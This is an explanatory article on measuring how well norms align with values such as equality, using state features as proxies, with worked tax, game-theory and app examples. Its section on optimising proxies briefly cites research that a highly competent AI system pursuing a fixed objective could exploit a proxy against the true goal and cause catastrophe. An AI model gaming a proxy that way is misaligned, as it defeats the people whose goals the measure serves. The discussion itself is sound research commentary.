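# State features as proxies for values in measuring alignment

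## Why alignment with a value is measured through features of the world

In the study of alignment, a proxy is an observable quantity that stands in for a value such as fairness or welfare, which cannot be measured directly. Suppose that a city runs its taxes with software and wants the software to be aligned with equality. The city has a record of what each resident owns, so it can calculate the spread of wealth, meaning how far apart the residents' holdings are. The narrower the spread the software leaves, the better aligned with equality the city considers it. Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which many people or programs act on a shared environment, have formalized this procedure. The problem of measuring something that cannot be observed directly also arises in measurement theory, in research on algorithmic fairness, and in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial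 and error to raise a numerical reward.

A state is a complete description of the modelled world at one moment. In the city, it consists of every resident's wealth on a given day, plus whatever else the designer chose to record. A feature is a measurable property of a state, such as the spread of wealth or the number of residents in debt. An action takes the world from one state to another, as when an employer pays a salary, and a path is a sequence of states linked by actions, such as a year of paydays. The spread of wealth is a proxy only because people measure it in place of equality.

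### A tax on a salary

A norm is a rule that changes which states the actions in a system lead to. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) explains this with an income tax. Without taxes, the action "salary received" leads to a state in which the worker has the old balance plus the whole salary. A norm that introduces a 20% tax modifies this action so that it leads to a state with the old balance plus 80% of the salary. For example (the numbers are not from the paper), a worker with 1,000 in the bank and a salary of 2,000 ends payday with 3,000 without the tax and 2,600 with it, despite having done the same thing in both cases.

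A second worker also has 1,000 in the bank but earns a salary of 10,000. The tax narrows the gap between the two workers' balances after payday from 8,000 to 6,400, so by the city's measure it has moved the world towards equality. But the final gap depends on how the city spends the 2,400 it has collected. If it pays half to each worker, the gap stays at 6,400. If it pays everything to the better-paid worker, as a badly designed rebate might, the gap grows to 8,800, which is wider than it would be without the tax.

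The bad rebate shows why one might look at states and not only at rules. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, measure the alignment of a set of norms "through state features that are designated as proxies for the value in question". They contrast this with earlier work by Serramià and colleagues, in which the designer declares beforehand how much each norm supports each value, and the search for good norms takes the declaration as given. Montes and Sierra hold that one has to check what the norms bring about. A designer could easily declare that an income tax supports equality, but in the two-worker city the check gives opposite results for the same tax depending on where the revenue goes.

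There is also a more practical reason. Another line of research builds values into the agents' own reasoning, which requires full access to how the agents work inside. A city doesn't have that access, because residents, banks and accountants use their own software, which the city didn't write and can't inspect. The city can still set the rules and look at the balances.

The distribution of wealth is only a proxy for equality. Montes and Sierra follow the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in treating a value as an abstract standard that holds across situations and becomes a specific goal in each. Equality can mean redistributing wealth in tax policy, while between partners at home it might mean splitting the chores evenly. Grounding a value means deciding which features it refers to in a given setting, and in what combination. This produces a semantics function, which assigns a number to each state.

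Some features plainly don't belong in a measure of alignment with a given value. In an example from Sierra and colleagues, someone who values equality between men and women should care whether the two receive the same salaries and equal parental leave, but not whether engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000. Even this depends on the place, because in a town where nearly all the engineers are men, their pay would be evidence about the gap between the sexes. Montes and Sierra leave such decisions wholly to the designer, so the formalism does not prevent a bad choice of feature.

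The method is also new. In *Measuring Value Alignment*, Barez and Torr (2023) restate the formalism with the same 20% tax. They concede that their version had not yet been tested empirically and that human values are hard to express mathematically.

### Judging a system by the states it produces

The method assumes that one should judge a system by the states it produces, as both Sierra and colleagues and Montes and Sierra state openly. Philosophers call this consequentialism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Consequentialism* defines as the view that normative properties, such as the rightness of an act, depend only on consequences. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) applies the term to the objectives that designers give to AI systems. An objective is consequentialist if it scores the outcome regardless of how the outcome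 came about, and deontological if it scores the actions directly, as when a program learns to imitate what people do. The paper also explains that consequentialist objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. Likewise, the city can ask for a narrower spread without knowing which tax schedule would produce it.

Taken strictly, the assumption excludes anything that is not a consequence, such as a right that officials violated along the way, the procedure by which the council adopted the tax, or the motive for choosing one schedule over another. A defender of the assumption can put some of this back by recording history in the state. For example, if Friday's description of the city records that officials unlawfully seized a house on Tuesday, the score drops.

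It is less clear how much this repair achieves. *Distributive Justice*, by the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), presses the objection against the kind of feature the city uses. It describes "current time-slice" principles, which judge a distribution only by who has what now. Under such a principle, my having ten and your having five is exactly as just as the reverse, because the two distributions have the same profile. Nozick thinks most people do not accept that such principles cover everything relevant to justice. To judge whether the small share of a prisoner convicted of murder or war crimes is just, for example, people want to know what the prisoner did. The spread of wealth is a pure time-slice measure, and it would not change if two residents' bank balances were swapped overnight.

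Keeping earlier years' figures does not answer Nozick's objection. He held that principles applied to a whole sequence of distributions have the same difficulty, because the figures don't reveal what matters about the past. Two snapshots can show that 500 moved from one resident to another, but not whether it was a gift, a wage or a theft. Someone has to find that out and record it. Montes and Sierra score only the last state of a path, but point out that one could score every state along it. That would account for the earlier inequality in a city that was badly unequal for nine years and equal in the tenth, but it still would not show whether a transfer was a theft.

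Rights are even harder to represent as features of the world. In a well-known case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, a surgeon could save five patients by killing a sixth person for the organs. Some consequentialists reply that a killing is worse than a death, so the operation makes the world worse. But if the five are dying because somebody tried to murder them, the operation reduces the number of killings, and a score that counts killings as worse than other deaths favours it again. Representing a right as a feature of the state makes its violations a quantity to keep low, which is not how most people who believe in rights think of them. If the city subtracts points for unlawful seizures, for example, one seizure that prevents five others will improve its score.

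One reply is that the value of a world depends on the standpoint from which it is judged. The world with the operation may be better from an observer's standpoint, but it is worse from the surgeon's, because in it the surgeon kills someone. Sierra and colleagues allow for this difference by attaching every preference between states to a particular agent, whereas a single score for the whole city leaves it out.

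With a rich enough state, consequentialism may exclude almost nothing. Some philosophers have argued that any plausible moral theory can be represented as a version of it, in which case, as the Encyclopedia remarks, the label means little. Marklund and colleagues allow an outcome to be a whole trajectory of observations, which already includes much of the history. In practice, what the state records limits what can be judged. If the city's state contains only balances, the city can't judge anything else. Motives are probably the worst case, since nobody can observe them and the city would need a further proxy for them.

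Sierra and colleagues add in a footnote that consequentialism "eventually commits to commensurable values", meaning values that can be weighed on a common scale, though not to any one way of combining them. This seems too strong as a claim about consequentialism in general, since the Encyclopedia mentions consequentialists who hold that some values cannot be compared and that some dilemmas therefore have no resolution. The commitment comes from the scoring, because once a designer gives each state a single number for equality and privacy together, that number contains a rate of exchange between the two, whether or not anybody meant to set one.

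### Reading a proxy and optimising it

The city can use the spread of wealth in two ways. It can measure the spread, with an official computing and publishing the figure each January under a tax schedule that the council adopted for a mix of reasons. Or it can optimise the spread, by simulating thousands of schedules in software and adopting the one that gives the smallest spread. The calculation is the same in both cases, but optimising requires the spread to be a much better proxy.

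Suppose the city's record covers bank deposits but leaves out paintings, cash and property abroad. Under the tax schedules that councils have usually adopted, the gap in deposits and the gap in total wealth rise and fall together, so the first is a decent guide to the second. But a search through thousands of candidate schedules can turn up one that taxes large deposits heavily and leaves everything else alone. The richest residents respond by buying paintings, so the gap in deposits nearly vanishes while the gap in wealth hardly changes. The search ranks this schedule first even though the software is working correctly, because it selects for the smallest gap in deposits, and a schedule can shrink that gap without making people more equal.

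One problem is that the search went beyond the range of schedules under which anyone had seen deposits and wealth move together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a positive correlation between proxy and target in some reference set of cases is limited evidence that they are associated, and does not establish that the policy that maximises the proxy also maximises the target. The correlation comes from observed outcomes, while the maximising policy may be one that nobody has tried. The other problem is that residents had no reason to move their money while the official only published the figure, but gained one when the official began using it to set their taxes.

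A stronger search can make the outcome worse. A clerk who compares four schedules by hand will probably never find the one that taxes only deposits. Marklund and colleagues similarly argue that, under conditions they specify, an AI system with a fixed consequentialist objective is safe if its behaviour is simple or random, and that the catastrophic risk comes from extraordinary competence at pursuing the objective.

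A number tends to stop tracking the thing it stands for once people or programs work to change the number. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed it in monetary policy. Goodhart (2006), in *The ECB and the Conduct of Monetary Policy*, writes that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Marilyn Strathern with the later, more familiar generalisation, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, and applies it to the benchmarks developers use to test AI models. A benchmark score is informative as long as it correlates with the ability behind it, and the correlation weakens when developers train on data that includes the test items or report their results selectively.

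Strathern's version drops the word "tends", which matters because not every proxy becomes harmful under optimisation, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions. Whether more optimisation leaves the target worse off depends on the measure, the choices available and the environment. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a range of cases. At one end, optimising the proxy remains useful. Further along it becomes useless, and at the far end it is harmful, because each further gain in the proxy makes the outcome worse by the standard of the true goal. The city's deposit tax is near the middle, because it greatly improves the number but barely improves equality. It would become harmful if the paintings rose in value and left their owners further ahead than before.

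The city cannot predict from old correlations where on this range its proxy will fall. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that a proxy needs validation under the pressures and interventions that it will guide. The city would therefore need to audit everything that a sample of households owns, including paintings, after the software has started to set taxes by the deposit gap. Ten years of earlier records are weak evidence about the software's first year, because the councils in those years never aimed at that gap.

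## How a designer turns a value into a function of the state

Someone has to decide that equality is about wealth before the city can measure the spread of wealth. One can divide the designer's work into five steps: name the value, fix the setting, choose a goal that expresses the value there, choose features of the state that bear on the goal, and choose a function that turns the features into a number between −1 and 1. The later steps do not follow logically from the earlier ones, so two competent designers can start from the same value and end with different numbers. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on farming technology, describes moving from one level to the next as translation rather than deduction.

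### From a value to a goal

The value can come from an institution or from the people who will use the system. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) gives an example of each. Doctors at a hospital in Barcelona already had four values from medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. Fairness emerged as a value in meetings with prospective users of uHelp, an app that helps people find someone they know to lend them chairs or cover a shift.

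At this point the designer has only named the value. In Schwartz's theory, values are concepts or beliefs that people rank by importance and use to evaluate what happens. They take the form of different goals in different situations, and their purpose is to help people meet their biological needs, coordinate with one another and keep their groups alive. Montes and Sierra formalize the goal rather than the value or its purpose, because people can check whether a system reaches a goal and because evolutionary survival is not a concern for software agents.

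The setting determines which features a designer can observe. In tax policy, the state features are financial balances, while in a household they might be each partner's hours of housework. A function of balances can't score housework, so a designer who has measured equality in tax policy needs new features and a new function to measure it in a household.

Even within one setting, a value can be translated into several different goals. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024), a handbook chapter on building moral values into technology, gives three accounts of privacy for a health app. If privacy is secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as possible and delete it after a while. If privacy is control over one's data, the app may store a lot of it, as long as users decide who sees it. Privacy can also mean that information goes only where the norms of its context allow, since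 most people will share medical data with a doctor but not with an employer. An app that keeps thirty years of records with the patient's consent therefore rates poorly if privacy is defined as secrecy, but well if it is defined as control.

Van de Poel arranges such choices in a hierarchy, with values at the top, norms below them and design requirements at the bottom. By a norm he means an instruction to the designer, not a rule that changes what actions lead to. *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), the Delft Design for Values Institute's account of one of his lectures, gives the example of hen housing. The value is animal welfare, and one norm is that a hen should have enough living space. The design requirements are at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen, about three quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, and a height of 40 centimetres over at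 least 65% of the area.

One objection to the hierarchy is that it lacks a level between values and norms, where the designer decides what animal welfare is. If welfare is a matter of how hens feel, for example, a designer might measure stress instead of floor space. Someone in the audience asked whether a designer who cares about animals should be designing a battery cage at all. The lecturer agreed that the question matters morally but said his approach doesn't cover it.

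A requirement of this kind is cruder than a semantics function. It is pass or fail, so a cage with 450 square centimetres per hen and a barn with 4,500 both pass. It also describes the product rather than the world in which people use it. The audience brought up efficient light bulbs, which saved less energy than their designers had hoped because people installed more lamps. Montes and Sierra would score the state of the world after people had installed the lamps, so the extra consumption would lower the score if energy use were among the features.

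### From a goal to a number

Osman and d'Inverno (2023), in *A computational framework of human values for ethical AI*, break a value down into properties that a program can check in each state. They represent the value as a taxonomy, a tree in which each concept is more specific than the one above it and the checkable properties are at the ends of the branches. For example, they divide fairness into reciprocity and equal treatment. They then specify reciprocity as a balance of give and take, and equal treatment as an equal division of work.

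The first group to use uHelp, a community of single mothers, wanted to avoid members who asked for help and never offered it. For them, fairness meant a balance of give and take. A designer can check for this by comparing a member's requests with either her offers or the number of times others chose her to help. If the app counts only the times others chose her, it will stop a member who offers every week but is never picked from asking for help, although she has done all she could. Osman and d'Inverno imagine designers noticing this problem once the app is in use and adding the count of offers. A later community, which supported older people, rejected give and take because the older people usually ask for help without volunteering. Fairness there came to mean that the volunteers share the work evenly, so the relevant feature is the spread of tasks across volunteers.

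When several properties matter, the designer has to combine them. Osman and d'Inverno multiply the degree to which the system satisfies each property by that property's weight, then average the results. In their example, a community satisfies the give-and-take property, which has a weight of 1, to degree 0.5, and the even-workload property, which has a weight of 0.5, to degree 0.9. The score is (0.5 + 0.45) / 2, or 0.475. Because they divide by the number of properties and not by the total weight, a community that satisfied both properties perfectly would score only 0.75. Someone who assumed the maximum was 1 might think that community was still falling short.

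The last step is to choose the function. For Montes and Sierra, a score near −1 means that a state strongly opposes the value, 0 means it is neutral, and 1 means it strongly promotes the value. They bound the range so that a designer can compare values, since without bounds it would be hard to tell which value a system pursues more aggressively. But some features have no natural maximum. A member of uHelp could make a thousand requests for every offer, so the designer has to pick a ceiling for that ratio in each application. Scores of 0.5 for fairness and 0.5 for equality are then comparable only in a limited sense, because each lies at the same point between limits that somebody chose.

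The two-worker city shows how much the choice of function matters. Suppose the designer uses the relative gap, which is the difference between the balances divided by the larger one, and scores each state as 1 minus twice that gap. Without the tax, the workers have 3,000 and 11,000, which scores −0.45. If the city collects the tax and keeps the money, they have 2,600 and 9,000, which scores −0.42. If it pays half of the revenue to each worker, they have 3,800 and 10,200, which scores −0.25. The absolute gap is 6,400 in both taxed cases, so a designer who used that instead would find that the payout did nothing for equality. Someone also has to justify setting the neutral score of 0 at the point where the poorer worker has half as much as the richer one.

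Sierra and colleagues leave the general form of the function to future work. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a grounding function as a list of scoring functions, one for each value. Designers can fit these scoring functions to data instead of writing them by hand.

### Four readings of equality in one game

Sierra and colleagues work through one example, a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gains 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 9 and the cooperator gains nothing. The state is the pair of running totals, so (6, 15) means that the first player has 6 and the second has 15.

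They then give four formulas, named below for convenience, that the first player might use for "equality". Each formula scores the move from one state to the next. The relative gap is the same as in the city, and a player's growth is the share of the new total that came from the latest round.

- Gap reduction: the old relative gap minus the new one.
- Discounted growth: the first player's growth, multiplied by 1 minus the new relative gap.
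- Lead: half of the first player's growth minus half of the second player's growth.
- Own growth: the first player's growth and nothing else.

Suppose both players cooperate in the first round and reach (6, 6). In the second round the first player cooperates and the second defects, which takes them to (6, 15). The relative gap rises from 0 to 9/15, so gap reduction gives −0.6. The first player gains nothing, so own growth gives 0 and discounted growth gives 0.4 × 0 = 0. The second player's growth is 9/15, or 0.6, so the lead formula gives 0 − 0.3 = −0.3.

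| Second round, from (6, 6) | New totals | Gap reduction | Discounted growth | Lead | Own growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | (12, 12) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only the second defects | (6, 15) | −0.6 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Only the first defects | (15, 6) | −0.6 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Both defect | (9, 9) | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |

Three of the four formulas give the first player a positive score for exploiting a cooperator, although this creates as large a gap as being exploited does. For the own-growth formula, this fits Sierra and colleagues' description of it as a preference for personal gain regardless of equality. But they describe the lead formula as a preference for personal gain only if equality does not fall, and it still gives 0.3 to the move from (6, 6) to (15, 6), which ends perfect equality. It does so because it compares growth rates and contains no term for the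 gap.

Some of these formulas are also not semantics functions in Montes and Sierra's sense, because those score single states. One can rewrite gap reduction as a difference between the scores of two states, but not own growth, because its total depends on the route between them. A player who goes from 6 to 12 in one round scores 0.5, while one who gains 3 in each of two rounds scores 0.33 and then 0.25, for a total of 0.58.

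Sierra and colleagues use the four formulas to compare three norms: no tax, a graduated tax and a flat tax. The graduated tax takes nothing from a gain of 3, 3 from a gain of 6, and 5 from a gain of 9. The flat tax takes a third of every gain. For each combination, they simulated 20,000 games of ten rounds and averaged the scores over the moves. In most settings, one player always made the same choice and the other chose at random.

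| Formula for "equality" | First always cooperates | First always defects | Second always cooperates | Second always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap reduction | Graduated tax best | Graduated tax best | Graduated tax best | Graduated tax best |
| Discounted growth | All tie | All tie | All tie | Graduated tax best |
| Lead | All tie | All tie | All tie | Graduated tax best |
| Own growth | No tax best, then flat, then graduated | Ranking unclear in print | All tie | No tax and graduated tax tie, ahead of flat |

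When both players chose at random, the three norms tied under every formula. Sierra and colleagues explain that random play already produces an equal society and that none of the norms makes it less equal.

Gap reduction ranks the flat tax level with no tax in all four columns because the formula measures a ratio. A flat tax takes more from the player who gains more, but it takes the same share from both players, so the ratio does not change. Suppose the first player cooperates for ten rounds while the second cooperates in five and defects in five. Without tax they finish with 30 and 75, a relative gap of 45/75, or 0.6. The flat tax multiplies every gain by two thirds, so they finish with 20 and 50, and the gap is 30/50, again 0.6. Under the graduated tax they finish with 15 and 35, and the gap falls to 0.57. If the designer had chosen the absolute gap, the figures would have been 45, 30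 and 20, and the flat tax would have beaten no tax.

Own growth is also a ratio, so a flat tax should leave it unchanged too. In at least two settings in the simulations, however, own growth ranked having no tax above having a flat tax. Money that the players held before the first taxed round could produce this difference, because the tax doesn't shrink it, but Sierra and colleagues do not give starting balances.

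The graduated tax has a drawback that gap reduction doesn't measure. It cuts each player's gain from mutual cooperation from 6 to 3, which is exactly what each gains when both defect. Over ten rounds, two cooperators would each gain 60 without the tax but only 30 with it, the same as two players who always defect. Gap reduction scores each of those rounds as 0 because the players remain equal. The simulated players choose without regard to their gains, so the tax doesn't affect their behaviour, but real players would lose their reason for agreeing to cooperate. The state also doesn't record where the tax money goes, even though that determined whether the tax helped equality at all in the two-worker city.

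### Who decides what the value means

Montes and Sierra leave the meaning of a value wholly to the designer, so the agents in the system do not learn what equality means in their setting, and the people who live under the norms have no formal part in deciding it. Osman and d'Inverno include these people as stakeholders, who discuss and agree on the abstract concepts, while engineers define the properties.

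Choosing the properties gives engineers more power than it might seem. In uHelp, they decide whether to count a member's offers or only the times that others chose her, and this determines whether she can ask for help. In the prisoner's dilemma, a designer who defined equality as a player's own growth could claim that, for a first player who always cooperates, having no tax serves equality best.

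In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 papers, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) worry that guidelines for AI too often describe values in vague language that developers have to interpret. Because these interpretations are subjective, systems may realize the same value inconsistently in different contexts.

Van de Poel holds that it is not up to designers or their clients to define which moral values a project should pursue. He doesn't leave the decision to stakeholders alone, because people can find it important to treat others differently on account of race or gender, and that does not make discrimination valuable. He suggests that the participants deliberate together about whether there are reasons to pursue each value. He also describes respecification, in which designers resolve a conflict between two values by finding another adequate way to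 specify them. This makes the question of who decides more pressing, because although respecification may lead to a better design, a team in a hurry could use it to pick whatever specification its product already meets.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes a more demanding version of the objection. It argues that representing a norm's content isn't enough to align a system with it, because the system must also have acquired the norm in a way that connects to people's actual normative practices. Otherwise a passing trend could take the place of a norm. By that standard, a formula for equality that a designer wrote alone would seem to fall short even if it were a good one.

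Montes and Sierra reply that the choice is at least explicit and open to revision. The designer writes the function down before the search for good norms begins, examines the norms it produces, and changes the function or the norms if the results are unacceptable. The Delft Design for Values Institute likewise argues that explicit choices let stakeholders hold designers to account. A written hierarchy can also help people find out what they disagree about, for example whether they understand privacy differently or only want different requirements.

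Designers will need to revise their functions because the meanings of values change. Van de Poel mentions the camera glasses Google Glass, which people experienced as an intrusion even when the glasses were not recording. A score based on the amount of recorded data would not have reflected this. Montes and Sierra hope that later work will derive the function from the value automatically, but this would take the decision away from the designer without giving it to the people affected.

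Writing a value as an explicit formula makes mistakes possible to find, but someone still has to check it. Osman and d'Inverno describe give and take as not asking for more help than one offers, but their formula requires the ratio of requests to offers to be greater than 1, which is the reverse. A member who asked ten times and offered twice would satisfy it, while a member who asked twice and offered ten times would score −0.8. The same inequality appears in the 2023 version. Van de Poel notes that designers still lack good methods for validating whether a design embeds the intended values. In this case, a single worked example would have exposed the mistake, and the members of uHelp could have checked it without reading the formula.

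## How scores of states become a score for the system

A semantics function assigns a number to a single state, but a norm can lead to many different states. Under the same tax schedule, the city can end the year with different distributions of wealth depending on who finds work, who moves away and who spends what. To measure how well the schedule serves equality, the designer has to combine the scores of those states into one number, the degree of alignment. Two designers who agree on the score of every state can still disagree about the schedule's alignment if they combine the scores differently.

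### Average change or final state

Sierra and colleagues start from preferences between states. Their function Prf(s, s′) gives a number between −1 and 1 for how much an agent prefers state s′ to state s with respect to a value. To score a norm, they take every path that is possible under it and calculate:

alignment = (sum of Prf(s, s′) over every transition on every path) ÷ (total number of transitions)

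This is the average change in preference per transition. It is positive if the norm tends to move the world towards states the agent prefers, and negative if it tends to move the world away from them.

Montes and Sierra use the semantics function f directly and look only at where each path ends:

alignment = E[f(final state)]

E is the expected value, the average over all paths weighted by their probabilities. If a schedule leads to a final state scoring 0.8 three times out of four and to one scoring 0 otherwise, its alignment is 0.6. The first formula rewards improvement, while the second rewards ending in a good state, even if the city started in one.

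A set of norms that changes nothing therefore scores differently under the two formulas. Montes and Sierra define such a set as a baseline, and its alignment is the score of the initial state rather than 0. If the city starts at 0.7 and ends at 0.75, most of its alignment existed before the norms took effect. The designer has to subtract the baseline to find what the norms contributed.

### Estimating the score from a sample

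A realistic system has too many paths to list. Even the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with four possible outcomes per round, has over a million ten-round paths. Both papers recommend Monte Carlo sampling, which here means simulating the system many times for a fixed number of steps and averaging the results. Sierra and colleagues simulated 20,000 games of ten rounds each, and Montes and Sierra (2020), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, simulated 10,000 games of the same length.

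The sample has to be large because the differences between norms can be tiny. Suppose both players start with nothing (counted as equality), the first always cooperates, and the second cooperates half the time. There are only 1,024 possible games, so one can calculate the difference exactly. On the gap-reduction formula, the graduated tax beats having no tax by about 0.003 per round. With 20,000 sampled games, the typical random error in each average is about 0.0001, which is small enough to make the difference easy to detect, but with 20 games the error would be about as large as the difference.

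### Why changes cancel out

Some preferences, such as gap reduction, are simply differences between the scores of two states. Write g(s) for the score of a state, so that Prf(s, s′) = g(s′) − g(s), and consider a path of n steps from s₀ to sₙ. The preferences along it add up to:

[g(s₁) − g(s₀)] + [g(s₂) − g(s₁)] + … + [g(sₙ) − g(sₙ₋₁)] = g(sₙ) − g(s₀)

When the changes in score along a path are added up, the score of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The average change is therefore (g(sₙ) − g(s₀))/n, which depends only on the first and last scores and the number of steps.

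Suppose officials score equality in four cities from 0 to 1, once at the start and once after each of four years. The first city stays at 0.1 throughout and the second stays at 0.9. Both have an average change of 0, although one is terrible and the other excellent. The third falls from 0.9 to 0.1 in the first year, stays there for two more, and returns to 0.9 in the fourth. Its average change is also 0, so its years of severe inequality have no effect. Only the fourth city, which climbs steadily from 0.1 to 0.9, has a positive average change, 0.2 per year.

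A defender of the formula could say that it is meant to compare norms, not cities. If the second city would have fallen to 0.1 without its tax, then having no tax scores −0.2 and having the tax scores 0, and the difference of 0.2 measures the tax's benefit. Sierra and colleagues define this difference as relative alignment. It resolves the objection about cities that stay where they are, but not the problem with the third city, because a norm that causes bad years and then repairs the damage still ties with one that never causes bad years.

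Because of this cancellation, if every path has the same starting state and the same length, the average change is the expected final score minus the starting score, divided by the length. Both formulas therefore rank any two norms in the same order. They differ in how to interpret a single score, because only the final-state score distinguishes the terrible city from the excellent one.

Weighting the steps unequally would stop the cancellation. Montes and Sierra mention in 2020 that other fields often discount later transitions. If each year counts for 10% less than the one before, the third city loses 0.8 when it falls and regains only 0.58 when it recovers, so the temporary harm lowers its score. Sierra and colleagues suggest that one might instead give the distant future more weight. If this is applied to changes and each year counts for 10% more than the one before, the recovery adds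 1.06, and the third city perversely scores better than the city that stayed excellent.

### What the final state leaves out

Scoring the final state has the same problem with temporary harm. Montes and Sierra describe the final state as the ultimate consequence of the norms, but in a simulation it is only the state at which the designer stopped the run. They propose a fixed path length for computational convenience, but that length determines which state is scored.

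In the two-worker city, for example, the state scores −0.42 after the city collects the tax and −0.25 after it pays half of the revenue to each worker. If the city collects in December and pays out in January, the same policy scores −0.42 in a simulation that ends on New Year's Eve and −0.25 in one that runs a month longer.

The score also omits anything that happens after the last step. A city could borrow heavily to pay its poorer residents for ten years and go bankrupt in the eleventh. A ten-year simulation would give this policy an excellent score unless the designer had included debt among the features. Rerunning the simulation with a longer horizon is an easy check, but it only moves the cut-off. Scoring the final state makes more sense when the process actually ends, as when a school finishes allocating its places.

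### Which paths count, and for how much

Sierra and colleagues pool all transitions before averaging. Barez and Torr build on their work, but average within each path and then average the results across paths. The two methods can differ only if the paths vary in length. Suppose a norm produces one path of a single step, with a total of −0.6, and one path of three steps, with a total of 0. Pooling gives −0.6/4, or −0.15. Averaging path by path gives (−0.6 + 0)/2, or −0.30.

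The choice between pooling and scoring path by path can reverse a ranking. A second norm that loses 0.2 at every step scores −0.2 by either method, so it ranks below the first norm under pooling and above it when scored path by path. Pooling gives long paths more influence. This is a concern when disasters cut paths short, because a car that crashes after one minute contributes far fewer transitions than one that drives safely for an hour.

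Barez and Torr illustrate their formula with a self-driving car whose state is Safe, Unsafe or Accident. Under one norm, the car always drives slowly. It stays in Safe, so nothing changes and the norm scores 0 for safety. Under the other norm, the car drives fast when it is safe, which can take it from Safe to Unsafe, a change of −0.2, and then to Accident, a change of −0.4. This path averages −0.3, but Barez and Torr report about −0.22 for the norm, over four paths that they do not list. Perhaps the four were Safe to Safe, Safe to Unsafe, Unsafe to Accident, and the full path, which average −0.225, but that is a guess. Pooling all the changes in those four paths would give −0.24.

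The preferences in this example are also differences between state scores, with Safe at 0, Unsafe at −0.2 and Accident at −0.6. A car that had already crashed when the simulation began and never moved again would score 0, the same as the car that always drives slowly.

Barez and Torr give probabilities for the transitions but treat all paths as equally likely. Fast driving takes the car from Safe to Unsafe with probability 0.8, and from Unsafe to Accident with probability 0.6. They don't specify what happens otherwise. If the car just stays in the same state, two steps of fast driving can go four ways:

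| Path | Probability | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, Unsafe, Accident | 0.48 | −0.3 |
| Safe, Unsafe, Unsafe | 0.32 | −0.1 |
| Safe, Safe, Unsafe | 0.16 | −0.1 |
| Safe, Safe, Safe | 0.04 | 0 |

Equal weights give −0.125, while the real probabilities give −0.19, because the accident happens almost half the time. On a real road, equal weights would probably make the score too low instead. If one trip in a million ended in a crash, that trip would count as much as an ordinary one.

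Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of equally likely transitions is false, partly because norms themselves make some states more probable than others. This is a serious limitation, since many norms work by deterrence. A speeding fine makes speeding rarer but still possible, and a formula that gives every transition the same weight can't reflect that change. Montes and Sierra's expected value can reflect it if the designer simulates drivers who respond to fines. More probable paths then appear more often in the sample, without the designer having to calculate their probabilities.

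### Scoring every state along the way

A designer can also score every state the system visits, rather than changes or endings, and combine the results. In 2022, Montes and Sierra mentioned the average and the minimum as ways to combine them, and their 2020 paper in effect uses the average. The preference for equality in that paper depends only on the state that a transition reaches, so later changes don't cancel earlier ones. They chose this preference because their game starts from perfect equality and they wanted to follow the disparity that arises later. The measures compare as follows for the four cities.

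| City | Average change | Final state | Average of all states | Lowest state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always terrible | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Always excellent | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Falls and recovers | 0 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.1 |
| Improves steadily | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The average distinguishes all four cities, but good years can offset bad ones. Taking the minimum prevents this, but it gives a city with one terrible year the same score as a city that is always terrible.

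Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation*, combine an average over states with a minimum for each state. They simulate a tanker truck that brings water to four villages during a drought, and score each state by how equally the water is spread across the inhabitants, with 1 for perfect equality. They use the average because the deliveries have no natural end. They also try to keep every state above 0.7, because they argue that a plan is unacceptable if it ever leaves people without enough water for basic needs, no matter how good its average is.

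A simple policy that always chose the most equal next delivery averaged 0.71, often fell below the floor, and never visited the smallest village. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train a policy that could accept slightly less equality at each step for the sake of later steps. It averaged 0.842 and fell below the floor once. When they added a penalty for falling below the floor, the average dropped to 0.812 and the policy stayed above the floor throughout. In a test from 1,000 random starting points, however, both trained policies spent about 5.6% of their steps below the floor.

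Setting a minimum for the overall score also doesn't protect each person. The smallest village has 25 of the 2,335 inhabitants. If it had no water and everyone else had equal amounts, the score would still be about 0.99. To guarantee that everyone has enough for basic needs, the designer would have to set a minimum for the water each person has. Any harm of limited duration also eventually makes almost no difference to an average over a very long run.

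### Scoring the norm directly

All of these methods need a model of what happens under a norm. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) instead takes as input a rate from −1 to 1 for how far each norm supports each value. At an airport border, for instance, letting all passengers cross freely gets 1 for free movement and −1 for safety, while making them fill in a form gets the opposite. A program then picks the compatible set of norms with the most support, giving more weight to the values that society prefers.

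In the border example, society prefers free movement, and the paper's solution is to let everyone cross while requiring a form from either locals or visitors. But at the stated rates, the form subtracts exactly as much from the score as free crossing adds, so free crossing without a form should score higher. The paper's solution follows if one counts only the support for each value and not the opposition.

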